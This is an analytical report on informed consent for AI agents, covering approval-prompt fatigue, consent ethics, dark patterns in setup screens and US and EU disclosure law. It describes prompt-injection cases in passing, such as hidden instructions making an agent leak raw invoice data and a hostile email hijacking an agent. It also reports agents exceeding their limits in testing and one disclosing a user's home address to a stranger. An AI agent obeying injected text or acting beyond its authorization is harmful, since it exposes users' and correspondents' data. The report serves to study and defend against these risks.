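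Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%. The decline fits the research on habituation, but fatigue could also explain it, and testers who reached that many prompts may have been hastier from the start. The early figure is more worrying because it means testers approved more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands before they had seen many prompts in that session. Repetition within the session therefore can't be the whole explanation. Some testers may already have had a habit of approving prompts, and others may not have recognized the danger.

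The experiment probably overstates how careless users are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if something went wrong. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, since it published the figures in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default. Still, the true rate among ordinary users would be reassuring only if it were several times higher than the rate Anthropic found.

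Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, and takes this as a sign that they look at plans more closely than commands. That may well be true, because plans come up less often and are easier to read. But a developer can also reject a plan because they want the work done differently. The figure shows that people will push back when a decision matters to them, but it doesn't show that they would spot an attack hidden in a plan.

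### Better prompts helped, but people still approved unsafe actions

Even a user who reads an approval prompt carefully can miss the danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the approval prompt shows that the file contains the raw data.

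The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
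| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version described what the action would do in light of earlier steps. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not that this broke the user's rule.

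People who saw more information clearly approved fewer unsafe requests. The benefit of organizing that information around the consequence is less certain. After adjusting for other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimated 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals with this version than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the danger came from how several steps connected, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each version.

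These volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the short description, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, though the dangers were often harder to see. One likely reason is that the volunteers had nothing to do except review requests, half of them unsafe. A user who is trying to finish a job and has seen hundreds of harmless prompts will probably be less alert. The results are therefore better evidence of which prompt works best than of how well any of them would work in daily use.

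The best prompt also depends on software that correctly traces what the agent has done. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor misses a violation, the user may see a reassuring prompt for a dangerous action.

People can also supervise an agent by watching it work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate screens, participants did some tasks themselves and watched recordings of an agent doing others. The websites contained dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they would not make if well informed and free to choose. Participants could skip an action they disagreed with, and letting the recording run counted as approval. According to Hossain and colleagues, supervision helped people avoid the dark patterns but narrowed their attention and added mental effort. Hossain and colleagues also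 cite a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster but gave them false confidence.

Standing disclaimers, such as a line saying that an AI system can make mistakes, need a different kind of test. Sharma and colleagues counted how often chatbots gave medical disclaimers but did not measure whether patients read or followed them. The experiments on passive warnings and habituation give little reason to expect that a line that never changes or interrupts the user will have much effect. It might still help someone who is already in doubt.

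### Browser warnings are an imperfect guide to agent warnings

The high rates at which people heeded browser warnings are unlikely to carry over to routine approval prompts. A browser displays a phishing warning when a site matches a list of known dangers. An ordinary approval prompt appears before an agent takes a certain kind of action, such as running a command, whether or not anything is wrong. If a developer answered 100 prompts a day and one in 10,000 was dangerous, they would approve harmless requests for an average of 100 working days before meeting a dangerous one. Browser warnings are also much rarer than this. Most Chrome users saw at most one connection warning a month when Felt and colleagues tested their redesign.

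They may carry over better to prompts that follow a detection. The question the Atlas agent asked the user after catching the resignation-letter attack was rare and had a specific cause, like a phishing warning. Claude Code's auto mode can also produce such prompts, since Claude sometimes asks the user for permission after the second model blocks an action. Anthropic's experiment tested responses to routine prompts, so it can't show whether people respond better to these rarer ones.

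Warnings that interrupt users work best when companies use them sparingly. Firefox's active warning protected everyone in the phishing experiment, but Anthropic says developers can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from its prompts. Specific prompts help people judge an action, but they take time to read. People needed 33 seconds for the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, so 100 such decisions would take 55 minutes. Few users would accept that, so a company has to choose which actions get a detailed prompt.

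A warning also needs to offer a safe action that people can take immediately. In the phishing experiment, some people noticed the passive warning but didn't know what to do about it. Advice to "be careful" with an agent doesn't tell users what to do either. An instruction to use logged-out mode is better, especially if the button is on the same screen. If the user ignores an approval prompt, the agent at least waits instead of acting.

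Onboarding screens also have a timing problem. Felt and colleagues noted in the Android study that C-HIP assumes people will act on a warning immediately. That assumption fits browser warnings, which appear just as someone is about to enter a dangerous site. OpenClaw shows its warning once, during setup, but the danger may come weeks later in an email the user never opens. By then the warning can help only if the user remembers it or if it led them to limit the agent's access during setup.

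## Is clicking "allow" informed consent?

A user can read a permission prompt, click "allow" and still not have agreed to what the agent does next. Matt Robb let Muse sell his keyboard, but he didn't mean to let it give a stranger his home address. Medical ethicists have studied this problem closely, because some of what doctors do could count as assault without the patient's agreement.

### What consent requires

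Writers on medical consent usually divide it into five elements: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and the consent itself. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, suggest that this list may be more widely accepted than anything else in the field.

They accept it as a guide to hospital rules but not as a definition, because a physician who already knows all about an operation can consent to it without any disclosure. They also think "agreement" is too weak for the last element, since a patient may go along with a doctor's plan the way a child submits to a punishment. To consent, the patient must authorize the treatment, which means knowingly giving someone else the right to act and accepting some responsibility for the result.

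Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of informed consent. One is autonomous authorization, in which a person intentionally authorizes something, with substantial understanding and without others controlling the decision. The other is "effective" consent, which is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on a form. In their example, a 19-year-old thinks carefully and decides to give her twin a kidney, in a state where people can't consent to surgery until they are 21. Her authorization is autonomous but not effective. A patient who signs a form without reading it may have given effective consent without autonomously authorizing anything, and the same can happen when a user clicks "allow".

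In *Some limits of informed consent*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people consent to an action under some description of it, and that their consent doesn't automatically extend to everything the description implies or the action causes. At Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, some parents who had agreed to the removal of tissue from their dead children later objected that they had not agreed to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were logically correct. Similarly, Robb agreed to give Muse access to his Marketplace profile, but not to the disclosure of the address in it.

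O'Neill doubts that more detailed permission requests are the answer, because there is always more detail to add and too much overwhelms the reader. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, argue that consent can never be fully specific and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. In their view, consent is a limited, controlled way to waive particular rights or obligations. A patient who agrees to an operation gives up the right not to be cut by that surgeon, but not the right to competent surgery. By the same reasoning, a user who gives an agent access to an inbox has not excused the company from building the agent carefully.

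### Many people in clinical trials don't understand what they agreed to

Consent should work best in clinical trials, where researchers usually explain the study, its risks and the alternatives before anyone signs. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of what participants, or the parents and guardians who consented for them, understood.

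| What participants had to understand or do | Share who did |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Their information would stay confidential | 66.2% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% |
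| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| Name at least one risk | 54.9% |
| What a placebo is | 53.3% |
| Randomization (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% |

About a quarter of participants did not know that they could leave, and nearly half could not name a single risk. Some of the studies questioned people more than a year after they consented, so some may have forgotten what they were told. But Nguyen and colleagues found no improvement over 30 years, even though much of the research on consent dates from that period.

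Results were more uneven in a newer review, *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (2024), in which Wu, Wang and colleagues combined 117 studies with 22,118 participants. They put understanding of confidentiality at 97.5% and of placebos at 4.8%. Participants' real understanding can hardly have risen so much on one point and fallen so much on the other, so the two teams probably weighted their studies differently. Wu and colleagues report margins of error below half a percentage point for both figures, which is surprisingly narrow given that Nguyen and colleagues found that studies disagreed about every element. In both reviews, participants had particular trouble with placebos and randomization, unfamiliar ideas that affect what will happen to them. Prompt injection is also an unfamiliar idea that affects what will happen to users.

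People also remember little of what they consent to on a screen. *Randomized study of two different consent procedures on recall* questioned roughly 1,100 people in a digital trial about alcohol. Only 6% said they recalled some details of how the researchers would analyze their data, while 35% recalled reading about the analysis but no details. One participant considered the question irrelevant, explaining, "I am expecting that you follow research ethics."

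That was a sensible expectation, because trials generally have to pass an ethics review before anyone can join. The review still protects participants who misunderstand the consent form. A company doesn't need an ethics committee's approval to sell an agent, so its customers' consent has to provide more of the protection.

### Almost nobody reads the terms online

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Almost three-quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would take about 16 minutes to read. Students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, and 93% agreed to them.

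NameDrop's terms allowed it to share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers. Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* quotes another clause, in which users agreed to "immediately assign their first-born child" to the network. The researchers found that 98% of the students missed these clauses.

The result extended beyond students. In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (2022), the same researchers repeated the experiment with 500 people aged 50 or over, but asked for a kidney or other "redundant organ" instead of a child. Of these participants, 83.4% accepted.

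These volunteers had little at stake because they believed they were reviewing a site before its launch, but real shoppers were no more careful. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) studied more than 48,000 visitors to software sellers in 2007. Fewer than one in 500 opened the terms, and those who did kept them open for about 30 seconds.

People read more of a policy when the text is short and already on the screen. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a 2013 experiment by Steinfeld in which almost 80% of people who saw only a link to a policy accepted it without clicking the link. Those who saw the full 451-word text spent close to a minute on it, about half the time needed to read it all.

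Consent can still be meaningful when someone hasn't read the terms, and few people could spare 16 minutes to read them for every service they join. O'Neill argues that someone who decides using limited but accurate information, and who can ask for more, has judged that it was enough and has not been deceived. Her argument depends on the short version being a fair guide to the long one. NameDrop's sign-up page was not a fair guide, because nobody would expect a social network's full terms to require them to give up a child in exchange for access. For an agent, the equivalent test is whether anything in the help pages or the system card would unpleasantly surprise someone who had read only the permission screen.

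### One user, one inbox and one payment card

Suppose a freelance writer connects her email and a payment card to one of OpenAI's dots. She connects the card through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for Pro subscribers in the United States on 13 November 2026, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI limits Wallet to people aged 18 and over, which is a crude check of competence. It doesn't screen out adults who are confused or seriously ill, though a doctor talking to such a patient might notice. O'Neill points out that even competent people find consent taxing when they feel unwell. Someone too ill to keep up with her paperwork is a plausible customer for an agent.

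How well OpenAI does on disclosure depends on the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three that courts have used in medicine. Under the professional standard, doctors tell patients what doctors conventionally tell them. OpenAI would do well by this standard, since most agent developers publish less. The reasonable person standard requires doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. A reasonable subscriber would probably want to know that dots overstepped their limits in almost a fifth of the longer task chains in testing, but OpenAI put that in an appendix to a system card. The individual standard requires doctors to disclose what matters to the particular patient. If the writer's inbox contains messages from confidential sources, a data leak could be far worse for her than for most subscribers, but OpenAI can't know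 that unless it asks.

To understand what she is agreeing to, a user needs to know at least that a stranger's email could hijack the agent and that the agent could exceed its instructions even without an attack. Nearly half the participants in clinical trials couldn't name a risk even after a formal consent process. Pro subscribers may be more technical than most people, but that doesn't guarantee they understand the risks. OpenAI could find out by asking new users to name one thing that could go wrong.

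Her choice is probably voluntary, provided the screen's design doesn't steer her. She can manage without a dot, as the security expert Hed Kovetz does. He told CBS News that he would "love to get that kind of help" but thinks the companies rushed their agents to market without enough security. An employee whose manager expects everyone to use an agent has less freedom to refuse.

Authorization is much clearer for the card than for the inbox. Before each purchase, the writer sees the items, the total and the card, and approves that one purchase with a check such as Face ID. The authorization for email is broad. OpenAI says dots take on "ongoing responsibility" and that users give them goals and define what the dots can do on their own.

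Broad authorization can be valid. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously let a doctor make every decision about treatment. But that patient has some idea of what doctors do, and the doctor has professional duties that limit what the doctor can choose. A user who gives an agent access to her inbox knows much less about what it might do there.

### Users give permission before anyone knows what the agent will do

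OpenAI promotes this open-endedness. On its launch page, it promises finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask", as Reynar (2026) notes in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*. In one of its examples, a dot noticed that an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. Because he had forgotten about the invoice, he could not have specifically agreed to this when he connected his accounts, and did so only when he approved it later.

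Asking at every step would fill more of these gaps, but people approve repeated prompts with less and less attention. Another solution is to limit the possible loss instead of listing the actions. OpenAI expects that users will eventually let the agent handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. If the writer sets a limit of $200 a month and the limit works, she can meaningfully agree to the risk because she knows the most she can lose in a month without having to predict what the agent will buy.

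Email has no such limit. A single message can reveal a source or end a friendship, so capping the number of messages would do little to prevent such harm. Requiring approval for each message to a new recipient would help, but the agent could still tell an existing contact something private.

O'Neill suggests making consent easy to withdraw, so that people don't have to foresee everything at the start. The writer can disconnect her inbox at any time, but that doesn't undo earlier mistakes. O'Neill makes the same point about medical treatment, where a patient can refuse more chemotherapy but can't have an appendix put back.

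### The company can't say how likely harm is

A surgeon can often quote complication rates from earlier patients who had much the same operation. OpenAI has no comparable figure for dots. Dots are only a few months old, attackers change their methods, and two prompt-injection tests of the underlying model gave rates that differed by a factor of 40.

Missing figures don't necessarily make consent invalid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ethicists generally accept that a person can give informed consent when a side effect is unknown because the science is at an early stage. Otherwise nobody could give informed consent to the first trial of a drug. OpenAI can make this argument about the rate of harm in daily use, which it may not know. The argument doesn't apply to what the company does know, including the vulnerabilities it was still addressing when it launched dots.

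OpenAI can also describe how bad the harm could be without knowing how likely it is. The writer doesn't need a percentage to understand that a hijacked agent might forward her sources' emails. If nobody knows how often this happens, OpenAI should tell her that too, since people may otherwise assume that a product on general sale has a known and acceptable level of risk.

### Other people never clicked "allow"

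The agent reads what the writer's sources sent her, although they haven't agreed to anything. Similarly, patients tell doctors about their relatives' illnesses, and nobody expects them to ask every relative first. O'Neill concludes that consent can't be necessary for all ethical medical practice. By analogy, the writer doesn't automatically wrong people who write to her by letting software read their messages. Email providers have long scanned mail for spam.

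However, a doctor who hears about illness in a patient's family must keep it confidential and normally uses the information to treat the patient. An agent can act on what it reads, including by writing to other people. In Robb's case, the buyer traveled to a stranger's home late at night because of messages he had no reason to think came from software. O'Neill warned in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) that consent may justify even less as new technologies store and handle personal data.

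Some outsiders can refuse to deal with agents. Constantin reports that United Airlines plans to block them from booking tickets, that Amazon stops them from buying on its site, and that Schwab and JPMorgan are also blocking them. A person who emails a friend can't refuse, and usually can't tell that an agent will read the message.

O'Neill's comments on public health suggest a better approach than asking every correspondent for consent. A government can't let each person choose how pure their tap water is, so it sets one standard for everybody. People who write to the user likewise can't choose how secure the user's agent is, so their protection has to come from a minimum level of safety that applies whatever the user has accepted.

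### Adults may accept a risk they can't measure

The best defense of selling agents now is that adults are entitled to take chances. People who buy the first version of a product often know it will have undiscovered faults, and they buy it to get the benefit early. Kovetz keeps agents away from his email, but the writer might reasonably decide that several free hours a week are worth a danger she can't quantify. Refusing to sell her an agent for her own good would be paternalistic.

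Several philosophers hold views that support this defense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some consider consent valid when a person has had a fair opportunity to understand, even if they didn't use it. Others think consent can be valid when people know they understand the risks poorly and go ahead anyway.

Each position requires something of the company. A fair opportunity means a short explanation on the screen where the user decides, with details one click away, rather than a warning in an appendix. If the company learns that many users misunderstand a permission such as "always allow", it should explain it again, as a doctor should when a patient has misunderstood an important risk. Users can knowingly accept an unclear risk only if the company tells them it is unclear. OpenAI's heading for dots, "You're always in control", gives nearly the opposite impression.

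Anthropic came close to meeting these demands in its August 2025 pilot, because volunteers could see the failure rate before they joined, which gave them a fair idea of how much was still uncertain. People who read only Meta's launch post for Muse had much less information.

The defense also covers only the product the user accepted. If a subscriber agreed to confirm each purchase with Face ID and OpenAI later lets dots make purchases without individual approval, she has not agreed to the change. OpenAI would have to ask her again and let her keep confirming each purchase.

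## When does design hide or soften a warning?

A company can put an accurate warning on a setup screen but design the screen so that most people skip the warning. It might put the explanation behind a link, or make the button for accepting a risk bright blue and the button for refusing small and gray. Harry Brignull, a designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for interface tricks like these.

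### What makes a pattern dark

*The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (Gray, Kou and colleagues, 2018) sorts 118 examples of dark patterns, collected mostly from social media and designers' blogs, into five strategies. The agent examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Strategy | What the designer does | How it could look in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Interrupts the user repeatedly with a request | The agent asks for the user's contacts after every task |
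| Obstruction | Makes an action harder than it needs to be | Full access takes one click to turn on and five menus to turn off |
| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays relevant information | The user learns only after connecting an inbox that the agent can send mail |
| Interface interference | Favors some choices over others on the screen | "Always allow" is a bright button and "Ask me" is gray text |
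| Forced action | Demands one thing before allowing another | The agent won't summarize email unless it may also send it |

Interface interference includes preselection, where the company picks an option in advance, and hidden information, such as a condition in fine print.

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) classifies designs by how they affect a user's decision. A design can make one choice harder than another, influence people without their noticing, create a false belief, delay information they need, or take options away. Under this scheme, a screen can deceive people by leaving something out, even if every sentence on it is true. The researchers' software visited about 11,000 shopping sites and found dark patterns on 11.1% of them. The true share was probably higher, because the software read only text and missed tricks that rely on color or button size.

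Researchers disagree about whether a dark pattern has to be deliberate. Brignull wrote that dark patterns "are not mistakes", and Gray and colleagues distinguish them from designs that are merely bad. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) compared 19 definitions from research, law and regulators. Eight included the designer's intent, and another eight didn't mention the designer.

The argument for requiring intent is that otherwise any clumsy screen could be called manipulative. The argument against it is that users lose just as much whether or not the company meant to mislead them, and outsiders rarely see the internal tests that would show what it meant. A California definition quoted by ACM (2023), the Dutch consumer authority, covers designs that substantially impair choice "regardless of a business's intent". The final version of California's rules made intent one factor to weigh.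 A company that knows a design impairs choice and leaves it in place can be at fault even if it didn't intend that effect.

That seems the most workable position for agents. Nobody has shown that Meta wanted Matt Robb to misunderstand "always allow" when he let Muse sell his keyboard. But if a company learns that people misread a permission and keeps the same wording, it does so deliberately.

### How much a screen can change the answer

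Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured the effect of dark patterns on large samples of American adults. Strahilevitz (2022), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, presented the results to California's privacy regulator. In the first experiment, participants answered questions about privacy and were then told, falsely, that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan that would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. The researchers randomly varied how hard it was to decline the plan.

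The control group could accept or decline. In the mild version, the choices were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". People who picked the second had to select a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version added screens of text with countdown timers, then one more prompt for people who still declined.

| Design | Accepted the plan | Expressed anger |
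|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 5.7% |
| Mild | 26% | 6.1% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 12.8% |

The aggressive design also led 11.1% of people to quit the survey, compared with 1.5% for the mild one. Counting those who quit as refusals lowers the acceptance rates to 37% for the aggressive design and 25% for the mild one, both still far above the control group's.

Strahilevitz considers the mild designs more insidious, because they more than doubled acceptance without making people noticeably angrier. A company that relies on complaints to find bad screens would probably miss these designs. In a second experiment, with 3,777 people, hiding the price in small gray print improved participants' mood.

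That experiment also tested a trick question, which asked people whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third accepted the plan by answering yes, but only half of them knew they had accepted it. Raising the monthly price from $8.99 to $38.99 made no statistically significant difference to acceptance. The free month may partly explain this, since most participants said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it.

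Dark patterns raised acceptance of the plan more among people with less education. Among those with a high school diploma or less, acceptance rose from 7.2% in the control condition to 17.8% with dark patterns. Among those with at least a bachelor's degree, it rose from 17.8% to 22%. Even with dark patterns, the less educated group was less likely to accept the plan.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) studied website pop-ups that ask people to accept tracking, which are somewhat like an agent's permission screen. Forty people installed a browser extension that added such pop-ups to the sites they normally visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page, so that refusing took extra clicks, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing the separate purposes or companies on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points.

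In 93.1% of cases, participants never went beyond the first page. Nouwens and colleagues concluded that anything people have to click to see "might as well not exist". The sample of 40 was small, mostly university-educated and partly from one researcher's own network, so the exact figures may not hold for other people. But each participant saw every design several times, which makes the comparison between designs stronger than the sample size suggests.

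Larger studies support this. A preliminary draft by Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) reports a similar field experiment in which hiding options behind an extra click was the most effective dark pattern, while purely visual changes had smaller effects. Nouwens and colleagues describe an experiment by Utz and colleagues in which acceptance of tracking rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were preselected, apparently because most people kept the designer's choices.

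A cookie pop-up blocks a page people want to read, and few expect anything bad to happen if they accept. Someone connecting an agent to a bank account may take more care, but they have already decided to install the agent and want to get it working.

### Five questions for an agent's setup

The same techniques can protect people. Google made Chrome's connection warning more effective partly by hiding the link to continue to the site behind the word "Advanced", which is obstruction by Gray and colleagues' definition. Strahilevitz proposes a "symmetry principle", under which refusing should be as easy as accepting and bad news as prominent as good news, but he would let companies obstruct options that few people would want. Google's design fits that exception, because few people would want to visit a site that might steal their passwords.

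The experiments suggest five questions about an agent's setup. The table applies them to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using each product's own documentation and setup text.

| Question | OpenClaw | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risky mode preselected? | The setup warning preselects "no", but outside a sandbox the agent runs commands without approval by default | Auto mode is the default on most subscription plans, but skipping all checks is not |
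| Is declining as easy as accepting? | Yes, but declining the warning ends the setup | Users can change modes from the keyboard |
| Does the request return after refusal? | The program stops asking once the user accepts | Some users in Manual mode see a line about switching to auto |
| Does the name conceal what the mode removes? | "Full" does, while "YOLO" hints at the risk | "Auto" partly does, while "--dangerously-skip-permissions" does not |
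| Is the danger a click further away than the benefit? | Not in manual setup, but the Mac app's automatic setup lists no security notice | Not for skipping permissions, but Anthropic gave auto mode's failure rate in a blog post |

OpenClaw preselects "no" on a warning that users see once, but the setting that affects them every day lets the agent run commands freely by default. Someone who sees the cautious default on the warning could reasonably assume that the other defaults are just as careful. At present, a new user can only accept the general risk or leave. OpenClaw could fix this by asking on the same screen whether the agent should run commands freely or check first.

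In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. So for people who approve everything, preselecting it in Claude Code is closer to Google's protective design than to a dark pattern, but that isn't true for people who read each command.

The name "Manual" suggests extra work and "auto" suggests convenience, but the modes differ in whether a person or a second model reviews the agent's actions. "You approve" and "AI approves" would make this clearer to a new user. Manual users also see a line pointing them toward auto mode. By Strahilevitz's principle, people who start in auto mode should see an equally visible line about switching to Manual.

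Anthropic's "--dangerously-skip-permissions" is the best name in either product, because users can tell from it both that the option is dangerous and what they give up. Microsoft does well on the third question. When Windows 11 users decide whether an agent may read files, they can choose "Never allow" as well as "Allow Always", so they can make a refusal last as long as a permission.

The companies' documents can't settle everything. Colors, button sizes and the exact order of screens matter too, and they can change with any update.

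### "You're always in control"

Reassurance can weaken a warning without hiding it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with the promise "you're always in control". *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, by the advocacy group Privacy International, compared that promise with the details of the launch and acknowledged several real controls. The agent had to ask before taking "consequential actions", users could delete browsing data and log out of sites, and OpenAI said it did not store what people typed when they took over the agent's browser.

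Privacy International noted that OpenAI left the tradeoffs to users. On personal accounts, the setting that lets OpenAI train its models on the user's data was on by default. OpenAI offered a guide to turning it off, but Privacy International argued that users shouldn't need one because the setting should be off unless they opt in. The group also asked what happens to the data of the user's family or employer, who have no control over the setting.

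The word "always" was too strong even for the approvals, because the agent sometimes failed to ask for confirmation in OpenAI's own tests. "Control" can also mean deciding what to connect, approving an action, stopping it, or undoing it afterward. OpenAI could fairly claim to offer the first and usually the second, but users can't stop an attack they haven't noticed or undo a data leak. Someone who reads "you're always in control" may well assume all four. None of the experiments above tested whether a reassuring heading makes people pay less attention to a warning, though a company could easily test this by showing half its new users a different heading.

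### The Meta AI app

Meta made the same promise about a chatbot in April 2025, when it launched the Meta AI app with a public "Discover" feed where people could see one another's conversations with the chatbot. In the launch post, Meta (2025) told users they were in control "as always", because a conversation would reach the feed only if they chose to post it. Under a later heading, "You're In Control of Your Experience", Meta introduced a setting that let users have voice on by default.

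By June, the feed was full of conversations that people seemed to think were private. Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider*, who drew attention to the problem, called the feed the "saddest place on the internet", as quoted in 404 Media's *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users With Feed of People's Chats*. Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* reported posts about bowel movements and whether a relative could be liable for an employer's unpaid taxes. One user had added "keep this private" to his public posts.

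Meta's statement was literally true, because the app did not share chats by default and people had to press a button to share them. A Meta spokesperson told Engadget that posting took several steps and that the company intended some friction. But extra steps don't help people who don't realize they are posting to a feed. Rachel Tobac, a security expert who has worked with Meta, explained that people don't expect a chatbot to have a social feed because other chatbots work differently. The Mozilla Foundation said the app lacked the familiar sharing cues of Meta's other apps.

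Meta then added a warning to the "post to feed" button that prompts would be "public and visible to everyone", with advice not to share personal or sensitive information. *Business Insider* spotted the change. The warning was plainly worded and well placed, just before an action people might regret. However, it seemed to appear only the first time someone shared a chat.

The warning's effect is hard to judge because, at about the same time, the feed began to show fewer text conversations and more AI-generated images and video, which may also have made embarrassing posts rarer. In *Meta* (2025), a petition updated in July, the Mozilla Foundation still asked for clearer text wherever shared content appeared, use of the phone's standard sharing menu, and a notice to everyone who had already posted publicly. The notice matters most to people whose chats were already in the feed, since a warning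 on the button came too late for them.

The case shows why a definition based on intent is too narrow. Meta may have believed that its users understood the button, but the strange posts in the feed were evidence that many did not, and that evidence matters under a definition based on effects.

### What regulators can do about it

*Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a September 2022 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes designs that create false beliefs, hide important information, lead to unauthorized charges or undermine privacy choices. The FTC accused Amazon of using such designs to enroll people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and make it hard to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds and a $1 billion civil penalty, without admitting wrongdoing.

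The settlement requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime, which it can no longer label "No, I don't want Free Shipping". This resembles the symmetry principle, and regulators could ask for a similar choice when users set up an AI agent. But the Amazon case was about subscription charges, which are easier to measure and compensate than the harm from a leaked inbox. It does not establish that an agent's permission screen would be unlawful for similar reasons.

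California's privacy law is more directly relevant. As Strahilevitz pointed out, it provides that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent." This rule is useful because the company loses the consent it used the design to get.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores information for users and spreads it to the public. A feed like Discover plausibly qualifies, but an agent working in one person's inbox probably does not. The article also excludes practices that EU data protection law or the general law on unfair commercial practices already covers.

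Data protection law may therefore matter more for agents. Where a company relies on consent to process personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans pre-ticked boxes and requires that consent be as easy to withdraw as to give. Companies have often ignored these rules. In September 2019, more than a year after the GDPR took effect, Nouwens and colleagues checked consent pop-ups on 680 popular UK websites. Only 11.8% met three basic conditions drawn from the law, and half had no "reject all" button.

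The European Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act to fill some of the gaps. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, argues that the EU's existing digital laws are narrow by design, but notes that skeptics expect the new act to duplicate them. A public consultation found broad support for binding rules on dark patterns, according to Europe.Table's *Digital Fairness Act* (2025). The law firm AKD, in *The Digital Fairness Act*, expected the formal proposal by the fourth quarter of 2026 and did not yet know whether it would be a separate regulation or a set of amendments. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a text. According to Goodwin, the law will enter into force by late 2027 if all goes well, so it offers no protection to people setting up an agent now.

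## What must companies tell users by law?

Rules on dark patterns limit how a company can design a screen, while other laws determine whether it must tell people about a danger. Some forbid companies to mislead customers, which can include staying silent about a risk. Others require a particular statement, such as a notice that a chatbot is not human. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws without AI agents in mind, so a company's duty to mention prompt injection often depends on how a regulator or court interprets a general term such as "material" or "significant".

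### American law mainly targets misleading silence

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices and covers most companies that sell to American consumers. It has protected consumers against deception since 1938, but it does not list the dangers that a company must disclose. The FTC (2016) restated that a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do.

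Under the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a company deceives people by omission if it leaves out information they need to avoid being misled by a claim or a sale. A company that advertises its agent as secure, while knowing that hidden text can sometimes hijack it, may therefore have told a half-truth.

If a company makes no claim about security, deception is harder to show. In 1984 the FTC decided a case about International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel at a driver who loosened the fuel cap. The company had known for years but had not warned farmers effectively. The FTC found that the company's silence was not deceptive, partly because such accidents were very rare and buyers don't have a definite belief about every remote danger. But it found the silence unfair because the injuries were serious, farmers could not reasonably avoid a danger they didn't know about,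 and a warning would have cost little.

The same argument could apply to a company that makes AI agents and never mentions hijacking, since users can't see instructions hidden in a web page. But the harm would usually be lost data or money, and the damage from a leaked inbox is harder to value than a burn injury.

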